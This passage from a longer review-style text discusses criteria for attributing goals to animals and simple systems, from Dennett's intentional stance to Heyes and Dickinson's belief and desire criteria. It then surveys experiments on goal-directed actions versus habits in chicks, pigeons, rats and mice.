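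Stich (2013), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, warned that it may be premature to explain how humans evolved ultimate desires for other people's welfare, because it is far from clear that anyone has them. Piccinini and Schulz say that their own argument is not conclusive. Some of their evidence consists of familiar facts, reinterpreted. For example, people everywhere find infanticide a difficult decision, which Piccinini and Schulz take as a sign of an inborn desire to help children in need. But people might find it just as difficult if they wanted to avoid their own distress.

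Piccinini and Schulz also propose an experiment in which researchers would give people oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and reward their desire to help others. They predict that the people would go on helping long after the encouragement stopped. This could distinguish a lasting desire to help from helping for the reward, but not from a habit, which could also outlast the reward.

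## Criteria for attributing goals

To find out whether an animal has a goal, researchers need evidence about its behaviour and a criterion for interpreting it. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed criteria that differ greatly in strictness. A thermostat has a goal under the most lenient criterion, while even a hungry chick running towards its food may not have one under the strictest.

### Persistence and plasticity

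In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to define purpose without mentioning minds. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They were especially interested in negative feedback, where the remaining distance between a system and its target controls what the system does next. For example, a torpedo that steers towards the noise of a ship turns when the ship turns, because the noise then comes from a new direction.

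The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later developed the idea. Behaviour is plastic if it leads to the same end from many starting points or by various routes, and persistent if it continues towards that end after a disturbance. A dog going home shows plasticity if it gets there from the park as well as the shops, and persistence if it finds a way round a locked gate. An observer can check for both without knowing what goes on inside the dog.

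Caddis fly larvae can look impressively flexible. *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* (Heyes, 1987) describes how a larva builds a protective case by binding rectangles of leaf together with silk in a staggered pattern. If someone cuts the front of a finished case straight across, the larva clips leaves into new shapes that restore the staggered edge. The biologist Donald Griffin thought that building these cases suggested intentional action. But the larva may just respond to the edge in front of it. A rule for fitting each piece to the gap would produce different pieces for different gaps, without the larva having to represent the finished case.

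Even a marble in a bowl can meet the criterion, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever it is released and returns there after a nudge. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the disturbance and the correction to be independent of each other, which rules out the marble but not a thermostat. A marble on the side of the bowl always has a force pulling it down, because its position alone determines the force. A room can be cold with its heating off, so the cold alone doesn't explain why the heating comes on.

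The criterion is also too strict, because people pursue things that do not exist. A man who spends years looking for a unicorn never reaches one from any starting point, and he cannot stand in any relation to a unicorn because there are none. The philosopher Israel Scheffler illustrated this problem with a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole. One could answer that the cat would catch a mouse if there were one. That works well enough for mice, but it is hard to say what the man would do to catch a unicorn, because nobody knows how unicorns behave. It is simpler to say that he represents a unicorn and that the representation guides his search.

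Persistence and plasticity are still worth looking for, because a movement that never varies, whatever its result, is unlikely to come from a goal. But persistence and plasticity are features of behaviour, and mechanisms much simpler than goals can produce them too.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires helps to predict its behaviour, and is less concerned with the mechanism behind it. He calls treating a system this way taking the intentional stance. Someone who plays chess against a computer can't follow its calculations, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

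According to Heyes, Dennett regards an account of an animal's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires as a useful description, not an explanation. If the account predicts what the animal does, other researchers can use it to guide their search for the internal states that cause the behaviour. Dennett does not distinguish between systems that really have beliefs and desires and systems that merely act as if they did. Griffin, by contrast, held that animals have conscious thoughts and that these thoughts explain what they do.

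Researchers can test predictions made from the intentional stance. Suppose a dog is digging under a fence because it wants a bone and believes the bone is on the other side. If the dog is rational, it should stop digging when it sees someone take the bone away. When several accounts fit the evidence, Dennett prefers to credit the animal with thoughts about things rather than thoughts about other animals' thoughts, provided the simpler account still portrays the animal as rational.

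Heyes objects that Dennett gives no clear idea of what it is to be rational. He also accepts that some animal behaviour does not merit a description in terms of beliefs and desires, but gives no adequate guidance on how to recognise it. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to distinguish goals from routines. One can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18, and the prediction will be correct. (Computer scientists have since tried to make the idea more precise with formal measures for software agents.)

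In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett complains that much of Dennett's writing sounds as if people could describe an animal however they liked, which would also let them attribute thoughts and wants to thermostats. Bennett thinks such a description is justified only if it reveals a pattern that a chemical explanation would miss.

Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, gives the example of an animal threatened by a predator. An observer who knows roughly what the animal wants and believes may predict that it will do something to improve its chances, without knowing whether it will climb, swim or lie still. A physiologist with detailed but imperfect knowledge of its brain may predict that it will go to a tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will hold on tightly enough to escape. Climbing, swimming and lying still belong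 together because the animal does each of them to get away, though they may have nothing distinctive in common in the brain.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett treats the discovery that a single mechanism produces a behaviour as a reason not to explain that behaviour by beliefs and desires. This criterion counts against attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat, because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does.

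It is also easy to invent beliefs and desires to explain an animal's behaviour. An animal that climbs a tree may want food and think that the treetop is edible, or want warmth and think that there is a fire up there. An observer can infer what it believes from its behaviour only by knowing what it wants, and vice versa. Bennett proposes to limit the possible explanations by linking beliefs to what the animal can see, hear and smell, and by assuming that its basic desires change slowly or for visible reasons, such as a large meal. He adds a rule against crediting an animal with a richer belief than its behaviour requires. For example, there is reason to say that a rabbit believes a predator is near if the sights, sounds and smells that make it bolt have nothing simpler in common than the presence of a predator, but not if it bolts from every shadow.

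These rules make the intentional stance much more disciplined, but they don't establish that an animal represents anything. Bennett does not claim that beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and a large enough set of routines could produce the pattern he looks for. In Schulz's example of ten landmarks, the animal with 30 stored responses and the animal with goals both find their way to the stream from everywhere, so an observer would have good reason to describe both as wanting water.

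### The belief and desire criteria

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed criteria for explaining an animal's action in terms of mental states. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates them in reply to critics. Under their criteria, an action warrants such an explanation only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief that the action causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome.

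A woman pressing the button for a lift would normally meet both criteria. She stops if she learns that the lift is out of order, because she no longer believes that pressing the button will bring it, or if a colleague tells her that the meeting is on the ground floor after all, because she no longer wants the lift. Somebody who went on pressing in either case would not be acting on that belief and that desire. Experimenters can't tell a rat that the lever is out of order, so they change what the lever does or make the food unappealing, then see whether the rat presses less.

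The belief and desire must also make sense of the action. Suppose a waiter believes his manager is watching and badly wants to make a good impression, and this makes him so nervous that he drops a tray. His belief and desire caused him to drop it, but he did not drop it to impress anyone. Heyes and Dickinson accept that mental states may cause such responses, but they would not count the responses as evidence of those states.

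The criteria do not require the animal to think about its reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, considers someone who sees that the last bus is about to leave and starts running. She cares about catching the bus, and running is a sensible way to do it, but she need not be aware of why. She may not have considered whether running would get her there in time or make the driver notice her and wait. Butterfill thinks that infants, dogs and rats also fit their actions to a purpose, although they show no sign of reflecting on reasons. A criterion that required such reflection would exclude them, along with much ordinary human action.

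### Chicks whose food ran away

An omission schedule directly tests whether an animal responds because it believes that responding brings food. The experimenter withholds the food whenever the animal makes its usual response and delivers it when the animal refrains. An animal acting on that belief should eventually stop responding.

In the best-known example, *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) trained 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, to eat from a cup in a long, narrow alley. He then used a device that tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for 20 of them and half as far for the other 20.

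Suppose the cup is 20 centimetres in front of a chick and moves twice as far as the chick does. If the chick walks 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup moves 20 centimetres away, and the gap grows to 30 centimetres. If the chick walks 10 centimetres away from the cup, the cup follows by 20 centimetres, and the gap shrinks to 10. The chick can therefore reach its food only by walking away from it. If the cup moves only half as far as the chick does, the chick can catch up by walking 40 centimetres towards it.

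Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. The chicks that only had to walk farther than usual succeeded on 94% of trials when the walls moved with the cup and 99% when the cup moved alone. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded on 22% and 35%, and most of them repeatedly chased it down the alley. Hershberger then switched the device off and gave every chick ten more trials with a stationary cup. All the groups succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the earlier failures did not come from weakness or lack of appetite.

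In the group where only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet. Every chick in this group improved at first by learning to walk to the tape and then turn round to eat. But with more practice they began to turn too early, which made the cup move away, and their performance collapsed.

One chick in the other group, known as No. 3, found a lasting solution and failed on only six of his last 60 trials. His tape moved with the cup and hung directly above it. He sidestepped along the alley with his head held high until the tape was in front of him, then lowered his head and ate. If he lowered it too soon and saw the cup, he chased it away as the others did, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. He had learned to work around his reaction to the sight of food, but the reaction itself had not changed.

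Heyes and Dickinson count such behaviour as evidence against a belief that approaching brings food. Hershberger interpreted it differently. He was testing William Powers's theory that animals use negative feedback to bring about perceptions they intend, and he concluded that a chick intends to see the cup loom larger. On this view, the chick chooses what to approach, but a fixed link between its eyes and legs controls how it walks. When the apparatus reversed the effect of walking, the link made the chick walk the wrong way.

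The two interpretations are closer than they look. Hershberger's chick may represent being close to the cup, and in that sense want to be there. But this goal does not explain why it walks forwards, since it does so even when walking forwards takes it farther from the cup. For most of these chicks, the sight of the cup seems to have determined which way they walked.

### A pigeon that undid its own success

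The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff thought the chicks might have had the belief after all. The chicks reached the food on roughly 30% of trials even when approaching was the wrong thing to do, and that might have been enough to sustain the belief, just as people keep waving at taxis even though most drive past.

Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of one pigeon. A small visual signal had consistently predicted food, and the bird had come to peck at it, as pigeons do. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. At first it pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the signal stopped predicting food and lost its attraction, and the pecking died away. Once the bird stopped, food followed the signal again. The signal regained its attraction, and the bird went back to pecking and lost the food again. The pigeon went through this cycle twice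 in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson write that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

Occasional rewards for pecking can't explain this, because the food came only on trials when the bird did not peck. The food it got by holding back restored the pecking. A bird that simply wanted food, and was getting it without pecking, would have had no reason to peck, even if it took the return of the food as a sign that pecking was safe again.

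This is a good answer for the pigeon. It is less clear that it covers the chicks, whose record does not show the same cycle. Some chicks improved and then got worse, but Hershberger attributed this to a conflict between going to the tape and going to the cup.

The pigeon may still have represented something. The signal may well have made it expect food, and that expectation may have set off the pecking. But the evidence makes it impossible, or at least very unlikely, that the pigeon pecked in order to get the food.

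### Whether such tests are fair

One of Allen and Bekoff's more general objections was that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food that the experimenter has tried to make unappealing, it may be pressing out of habit, or the experimenter may have failed to change what it wants.

Heyes and Dickinson agree and give an example from Dickinson's research. Changing rats from hungry to thirsty affects what they do, but only if they have previously had the sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they apparently do not know what the sugar water is worth to a thirsty rat. A researcher who expected thirst to change how much rats want sugar water, and saw them work for it just as before, might wrongly conclude that desire had nothing to do with their behaviour.

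A failed test is evidence against a goal only to the extent that the experimenter has good reason to think the animal's belief or desire changed. Even then, the conclusion applies only to one response, one outcome and one situation. For example, a pigeon that can't stop pecking at a signal might still use a lever in a goal-directed way.

Passing a test is not conclusive either. If the pigeon had stopped pecking for good, it might have understood that pecking prevented food, or the pecking might have faded because no reward followed it. Experimenters therefore also test whether an action declines as soon as its outcome becomes unwanted, before the animal can learn anything new about the action.

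The second objection was that the tests pay too little attention to evolution and natural surroundings. Dittrich (1998), in *Book review of Allen & Bekoff (1997) on Cognitive Ethology*, summarises Allen and Bekoff's view that animals' states of mind are as real as kidneys or stomachs and evolved in the same way. They may therefore work properly only in conditions like those in which they evolved. Bekoff and Allen (1997), in *Cognitive Ethology*, explain that researchers in their field prefer observations and experiments in settings as close to nature as possible for this reason.

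Hershberger's alley illustrates the concern. The chicks' ancestors never met a cup that retreated at twice their own speed, but they did chase insects, which also run away and which a chick can catch if it persists. Hershberger noticed that some chicks came to treat the cup as prey. He described them wandering off nonchalantly, pecking at the wall, then turning and lunging. His description may overstate their cunning, but if it is even roughly right, these chicks had more than a blind urge to walk forwards.

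Heyes and Dickinson argue that natural conditions are the worst for distinguishing a goal from a routine, because a well-adapted routine will look rational there. An experimenter can tell the two apart only where actions have unusual consequences, as in Hershberger's alley.

Allen and Bekoff are right about this, but the whole experiment doesn't have to be unnatural. A researcher could study an animal in its own habitat, with familiar food and obstacles, and change only what one action achieves. This would largely meet their objection, since a failure would be harder to blame on strange surroundings.

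Allen and Bekoff also argued that a response can fail the tests and still be a sign of a mental state. A predator might have a "search image" of its prey, or a bee a "cognitive map" of its surroundings, even if its behaviour doesn't follow rationally from a belief and a desire. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell such a response from one with no mental state behind it. Unless the map can guide the bee in ways that make sense given what it represents, it may exist only in the scientist's description.

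Heyes and Dickinson consider the question urgent because people so readily attribute minds to things. If the same kind of explanation seems to suit a dog, a sunflower that turns to the sun and a mimosa that folds its leaves when touched, researchers need to be able to say when it is wrong. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, is less concerned, noting that early chemists studied gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they knew about atomic structure, and that a strict definition based on those properties would have been premature. That is a good reason to treat any criterion as provisional. But the early chemists also had tests that could show a yellow metal was not gold, and Heyes and Dickinson are asking for similar tests for attributing goals.

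### Five simple systems

The criteria give different results for some familiar machines and organisms:

| System | Persistence and plasticity | Intentional stance | Belief and desire criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Met: it restores the temperature after someone opens a window | Met for Dennett, though the mechanism is just as easy to describe | Not met |
| Homing missile | Met: it follows a target that turns | Met: one can predict the pursuit without knowing the circuits | Not met if it steers by a fixed rule |
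| Bacterium climbing a chemical gradient | Met: it gets to higher concentrations from many starting points | Usable, but a simple rule predicts as much | Not met |
| Plant turning to light | Met: it bends again if someone moves the lamp | Usable, but a simple rule predicts as much | Not met |
| Lever-pressing rat | Usually met: it gets to the lever from anywhere in the cage | Met | Met in some conditions |

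The thermostat is the most disputed example. Allen reports that the computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to credit thermostats with beliefs, while the philosopher John Searle vehemently disagreed. The argument for McCarthy's view is that the tension of a metal coil inside the thermostat varies with the temperature and controls the heating. The plastic casing also expands in the warmth, but this does not affect the heating, so only the coil's tension could count as representing the temperature for the thermostat.

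Allen also considers a stricter test: whether a system can distinguish its representation from reality. A thermostat can't, because it responds to someone bending its coil by hand exactly as it would to a change in the weather. Some monkeys may be able to, though the evidence is only anecdotal. A researcher told Allen that male vervets, after a few experiences of being secretly observed through a one-way mirror, spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant in their cage. If the report is accurate, they may have grasped that they could be under observation even when they saw nobody.

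These arguments are about whether the thermostat represents the present temperature, which would be something like a belief. The better candidate for a goal is the dial setting, which stands for a temperature the room has not yet reached and helps determine whether the heating comes on. But nothing in the thermostat represents that heating makes a room warmer. If an electrician connected it to a cooler by mistake, it would switch the cooler on in a cold room and leave it on as the room got colder. Hershberger's chicks were in much the same position when they chased the cup.

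A simple heat-seeking missile steers towards heat, which is a cue that usually accompanies an aircraft. It follows an aircraft through every turn, so it is natural to say that it is trying to hit the aircraft, but it will follow a burning flare just as closely. A missile whose computer predicted the results of several possible manoeuvres and chose among them would be harder to classify, even if the two missiles looked alike in flight.

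Bacteria such as *Escherichia coli* swim in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point them in a new direction. They tumble less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so on average they move towards its source. This requires a brief memory of recent concentrations, but that memory records the past and does not represent an outcome. In the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that the bacteria also swim towards certain chemicals that they can hardly use as food. This suggests that the chemical itself guides the swimming, even though the function of the swimming is probably nutrition.

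A plant bends towards light because a growth hormone collects on the shaded side of its stem and makes the cells there grow longer. It can do this without representing the goal of being in the light. Some philosophers would nonetheless find representations in plants. Ruth Millikan holds, roughly, that a state represents something if similar states helped ancestors to survive by corresponding to it. Allen applies her theory to African acacias, which release ethylene when antelope eat their leaves. Nearby acacias react by producing more of a substance that can kill the antelope. On Millikan's theory, the ethylene represents the danger. But because the theory makes representation depend on evolutionary history, it can't be used to distinguish a goal from a routine that evolved for the same result.

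The strictest criterion leaves the question open only for the rat, because its lever pressing can become a habit with practice. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes Dickinson's later conclusion that two separable processes control such learned actions, one goal-directed and one habitual. A rat that meets the criteria in its first week of training could therefore fail them a month later, even with the same lever and food.

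## Experiments on learned actions in rats and mice

Under Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, a rat presses a lever in order to get food only if its pressing depends on a desire for the food and a belief that pressing produces it. Psychologists test for the desire by making the food unwanted (outcome devaluation) and for the belief by delivering the food whether or not the rat presses (contingency degradation). Many rats and mice pass both tests, but the same animals can fail after different training. A rat can also fail the devaluation test because it hasn't yet found out that it no longer likes the food.

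### Making the food unwanted

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns when it learns to press a lever. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On this view, the rat presses because pressing was followed by food in the past, but it need not represent food when it presses. Edward Tolman held that the rat expects the food. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, writes that the dispute made little progress until psychologists had experiments that could distinguish between the two views.

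Outcome devaluation is the best known of these experiments. It usually has four steps:

1. The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenter gives the rat pellets it hasn't pressed for and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few repetitions the rat refuses the pellets. (Another method is to let the rat eat its fill of them just before the test.)
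3. The rat gets access to the lever again, but pressing now delivers nothing. The experimenter compares its pressing with that of rats that still like the pellets.
4. In a later session the lever delivers pellets again, which confirms whether the rat really dislikes them.

The third step has to be unrewarded because otherwise a rat acting purely out of habit could pass the test. It would press, receive a pellet that now disgusts it, and soon press less because of the unpleasant result. Without pellets, all the rats learn only that the lever no longer works. If the rats that dislike the pellets press less from the start, they must have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad. A habit links the lever to pressing and contains no information about pellets, so a new dislike of pellets can't affect it.

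*Stimulus control of habits* describes rats for which testing without reward changed the result. Lithium chloride had clearly put them off sucrose pellets, but in the unrewarded test they pressed the lever as much as rats that had received harmless salt injections. They pressed less than those rats only in a test that delivered pellets, so the rewarded test alone would have made a habit look like a goal-directed action.

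Adams and Dickinson (1981) first showed that rats can pass the devaluation test, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They gave hungry rats one kind of food for pressing a lever and another kind regardless of pressing. According to Nelson, the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses. Adams and Dickinson then put some rats off the earned food and the others off the free food. When the rats were tested without rewards, those put off the earned food pressed less than those put off the free food.

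Both groups had been sick and had come to dislike a food about equally strongly. They differed only in whether pressing had produced that food. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately in each session. Illness or a general dislike of the cage would have affected both groups, so the rats' pressing must have depended on how they now felt about the food it used to produce. Because the food was absent during the test, this is good evidence of a represented goal.

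Experimenters can also make the comparison within a single rat. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, describe the usual design. A rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then eats as much as it wants of one of them. When it is next given the lever and chain, with neither producing food, it does less of whichever action used to produce the food it has just eaten. Fullness or sleepiness alone would have reduced both actions.

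However, the sight of the lever might remind the rat of pellets it dislikes, and its disgust might keep it away even if it didn't know that pressing produces them. This is a good reason to test separately whether the rat has that belief.

### Giving the food away

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and never gets one otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets in 5% of the seconds in which it doesn't press. Food follows pressing as often as before, so a process that only strengthens rewarded responses should keep the rat pressing. But pressing now makes no difference to how much food the rat gets. A rat that presses to get food should therefore press less, and Mannella and colleagues report that rats typically do.

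A rat might also press less because the free pellets fill it up or keep it busy eating. Training the rat on two actions helps test this too. If the free food is the kind that the lever produces, fullness and eating should reduce chain pulling as well as lever pressing, whereas learning that pressing is now pointless should reduce only lever pressing.

An omission schedule, which Hershberger used with his chicks, goes further by making the animal lose food when it responds. Nelson describes a 1998 experiment in which Dickinson and three colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets. Some rats earned 120 pellets on each lever and others 360. The rats then also received a sugar solution every 30 seconds on average without having to press, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. The rats with less training reduced their pressing of the lever that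 delayed the sugar, while those with more training pressed both levers at similar rates.

This suggests that the extra training had turned pressing into a habit, but failing an omission test is weaker evidence of a habit than failing a devaluation test. A rat that has earned hundreds of pellets by pressing has good reason to believe that pressing produces food, and it may need a lot of contrary experience to revise that belief. In a devaluation test, the rat doesn't have to revise any belief about the lever.

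### How training changes the result

In 1982 Adams tested whether practice makes rats less sensitive to devaluation. Nelson reports that some of Adams's rats earned 100 pellets and others 500, at one pellet per press, before Adams made half of each group averse to the pellets. In the unrewarded test, the aversion reduced pressing in the 100-pellet group but not in the 500-pellet group. When pressing delivered pellets again, the averse rats in both groups pressed less, so those in the 500-pellet group had not kept pressing in the earlier test simply because they still liked the pellets.

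Two further experiments by Adams suggest that habit formation depends on more than the number of rewarded presses. In one, rats pressed about 500 times for only 100 pellets. They remained sensitive to devaluation when Adams trained them over two days, but not when he spread the training over ten. In the other, rats received nine sessions of free pellets without a lever before making 500 presses, about one in ten of them rewarded. These rats were insensitive to devaluation, although they had as little rewarded practice as a group that remained sensitive. Eating many pellets in the cage had apparently contributed to the insensitivity.

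The rule for delivering rewards also affects whether devaluation reduces pressing. On a ratio schedule, the rat gets a reward after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast brings twice as many rewards. On an interval schedule, the first press after a certain time brings a reward, so a rat that already presses steadily gains almost nothing by speeding up. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams gave rats only two sessions on one schedule or the other, with 30 rewards in each session. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained rats. The difference remained when the experimenters matched the groups for the proportion of presses rewarded or for the time between rewards.

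Dickinson attributed this to how closely the rate of reward follows the rate of pressing. If pressing faster brings more food, the rat keeps getting evidence that its pressing affects how much food it gets. On an interval schedule it gets little such evidence, and on any schedule it gets less once its pressing becomes regular. Bouton calls this the dominant explanation but notes that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether it accounts for the effect of practice.

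Some rats stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive practice. In 1985 Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for the same food, with moderate practice on one and extensive practice on the other. The rats also learned to poke their noses into a hole for a different food. Devaluation reduced the first two responses equally. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues found that the effect of devaluation even seemed to grow with training.

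Bouton and his colleagues found something similar when rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, their rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets. In experiments without such a signal, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit. The rats had not formed a habit because only about half of the tones had brought a reward. When every tone brought at least one, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that a rat stops paying attention to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable.

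How often an animal has performed an action is therefore a poor guide to whether the action is a habit. Habits are not necessarily permanent either. Bouton reports that giving unexpected rewards, or moving the animal to a different cage, can make a habitual response sensitive to devaluation again.

### Mice with their heads held still

In most of these experiments the animals moved freely, which makes it hard to watch the same brain cells under a microscope for days while a habit forms. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for mice whose heads are held in place. The mice pressed a lever for drops of Ensure, a nutritional drink, flavoured with chocolate or vanilla. After initial training, one group spent two days, and the other seven, on an interval schedule that made a drop available every 30 seconds on average.

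Before each devaluation test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked for 45 minutes. It received the flavour it had earned in training on one day and the other flavour on another day, so general fullness could not explain a difference in pressing between the days. It could then press the lever for ten minutes, but pressing earned no rewards. Among the 27 mice, those trained for two days pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had earned (p < .0001), while those trained for seven days pressed about equally on both days (p = .63).

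The mice then had an omission test in which a drop arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the 20-second wait. The mice with seven days of training pressed more and so received fewer drops. They also pressed more than the other mice in an unrewarded test a day later.

These results extend Adams's finding to another species and another way of making food unwanted. One group had only five more days of training than the other, but both trained on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits quickly. Mice on a ratio schedule might have taken much longer to form a habit, or might never have formed one.

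### Rats that have not found out what the food is worth

Heyes and Dickinson pointed out that a rat switched from hunger to thirst can fail this kind of test simply because it doesn't know what the food is now worth to it. Psychologists call the process of finding this out incentive learning. Similarly, a runner who has only had sports drinks after races may buy one on a quiet afternoon and be surprised at how sickly it tastes.

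*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment by Dickinson and Dawson from the late 1980s. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for dry pellets, or the reverse. When later tested thirsty and without rewards, they pressed the lever more if it had produced the solution than if it had produced pellets, but only if they had previously consumed both foods while thirsty. Consuming the foods gave them no practice with the lever, so the rats that had not consumed them while thirsty had probably also learned what the lever produced.

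Lopez and colleagues found the same effect when thirst decreased. They gave 32 rats, in four groups of eight, a flavoured solution of either sugar or maltodextrin, a carbohydrate. Half the rats first tried the solution while thirsty and the other half while they had plenty of water. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for it. Before an unrewarded test, half the rats in each condition had free access to water.

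| State when first trying the solution | State during the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

The rats that had tried the solution only while thirsty kept pressing at full speed when they were no longer thirsty. Once pressing delivered the solution again, their pressing fell to 77% of its training level, close to the 71% of rats that had tried it while not thirsty. So the solution was worth less to both groups, but only the rats that had already tried it while not thirsty knew this before pressing delivered it again.

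In a further experiment, each of 36 rats tried one solution while thirsty and another while not thirsty. It then learned, while thirsty, to get one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. The rats were later tested after drinking enough water, with neither action rewarded. They did less of the action that had produced the solution they had tried while not thirsty. Both solutions had come in the same cage, so an association between the cage and a drink can't explain the preference, and the rats had to know which action produced which drink.

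Hunger works in much the same way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that rats that were no longer hungry pressed less for pellets only if, after training, they had already eaten pellets when not hungry.

Rats may have to learn that a food disgusts them. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats became ill once after earning sugar solution. The illness reduced their lever pressing only if they tasted the solution again before the test. Rescorla, however, had found that a single illness could reduce an action without further tasting.

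Balleine and colleagues suggested that the difference depended on how close the action was to the food. In their earlier experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, and a single illness did reduce their panel pushing. Rescorla's apparatus had no such panel. To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order and rewarded them with sugar solution in a single session. Half the rats received lithium chloride straight afterwards, and the others six hours later, when it no longer put them off the sugar.

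The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately did less of the second action than the others, but no less of the first. In another experiment, the first action did decline if the rats tasted the sugar again after their illness. An experimenter who tested only the first action, without letting the rats taste the sugar again, could easily have taken it for a habit.

Adams's highly trained rats and the mice with seven days of training are harder to explain in this way, because food devalued to the same degree reduced pressing in animals with less training. Rats made ill repeatedly can also taste the food after it has become unpleasant, and mice that drink their fill of chocolate Ensure can find out that they have had enough.

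### Two regions of the striatum

The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, helps select actions. Its upper part has an inner region, the dorsomedial striatum, and an outer region, the dorsolateral striatum. Damage to the two regions has opposite effects on how animals perform in devaluation tests.

In an experiment that Nelson describes, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged either the dorsolateral or the dorsomedial striatum of rats before training them to press a lever for sugar. The training was long enough to produce a habit in undamaged rats, which kept pressing after lithium chloride had put them off the sugar. Rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less. Rats with dorsomedial damage kept pressing, but since undamaged rats did too, the experiment couldn't show whether the dorsomedial striatum is needed for rats to press less once they have been put off the sugar.

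Yin and colleagues showed in 2005 that damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum made rats insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation. This happened even when the damage came after training, so the rats needed the region both to learn about the lever and to use what they had learned.

Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Dorsolateral damage made rats pass a test that undamaged rats failed, so the results can't be explained just by brain damage making difficult tests harder. That might have explained the effect of dorsomedial damage alone. The simplest explanation is that two processes can control the same lever press, and that either can do so when the other is impaired.

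The double dissociation leaves open whether the dorsomedial striatum stores a rat's representation of food or passes on information stored elsewhere in the brain. Mannella and colleagues argue that the prefrontal cortex represents outcomes and that the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, helps to choose among them according to their value. The evidence that rats represent food at all comes from the devaluation tests. After brain damage, rats can lose the ability to act on this representation and still press the lever.

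Forming a habit doesn't seem to erase what an animal knows about its action. Nelson reports that Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, part of the front of the brain, in highly trained rats. The rats' lever pressing became sensitive to devaluation again.

Manusky and colleagues similarly silenced cells in the dorsolateral striatum, using a virus to give the cells a receptor through which a drug could act. Among mice trained for seven days, those with silenced cells pressed the lever less after drinking the flavour they had earned, while control mice did not. The experiment involved 39 mice, but some of its controls were also among the 27 mice in the earlier comparison, so the two results aren't fully independent. Still, the test was unrewarded, so the silenced mice can't have relearned during it what the lever did. They must have kept that knowledge while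 their habit was in control.

Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, argue that habits also depend more on the rest of the brain than the word "reflex" suggests. They recorded activity in the dorsolateral striatum while rats learned to run a maze. With practice, this activity became concentrated at the start and end of each run, as if the brain had packaged the run as a single unit. But after experiments in which they switched off cells with light, they concluded that other circuits monitor and control a habit while the animal performs it.

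### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Computer scientists distinguish between model-free and model-based control of actions. According to Mannella and colleagues, Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that habits are a form of model-free control and goal-directed actions a form of model-based control.

A model-free agent stores a number for each action that reflects how well the action has paid off in the past. After each attempt it moves this number part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

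new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

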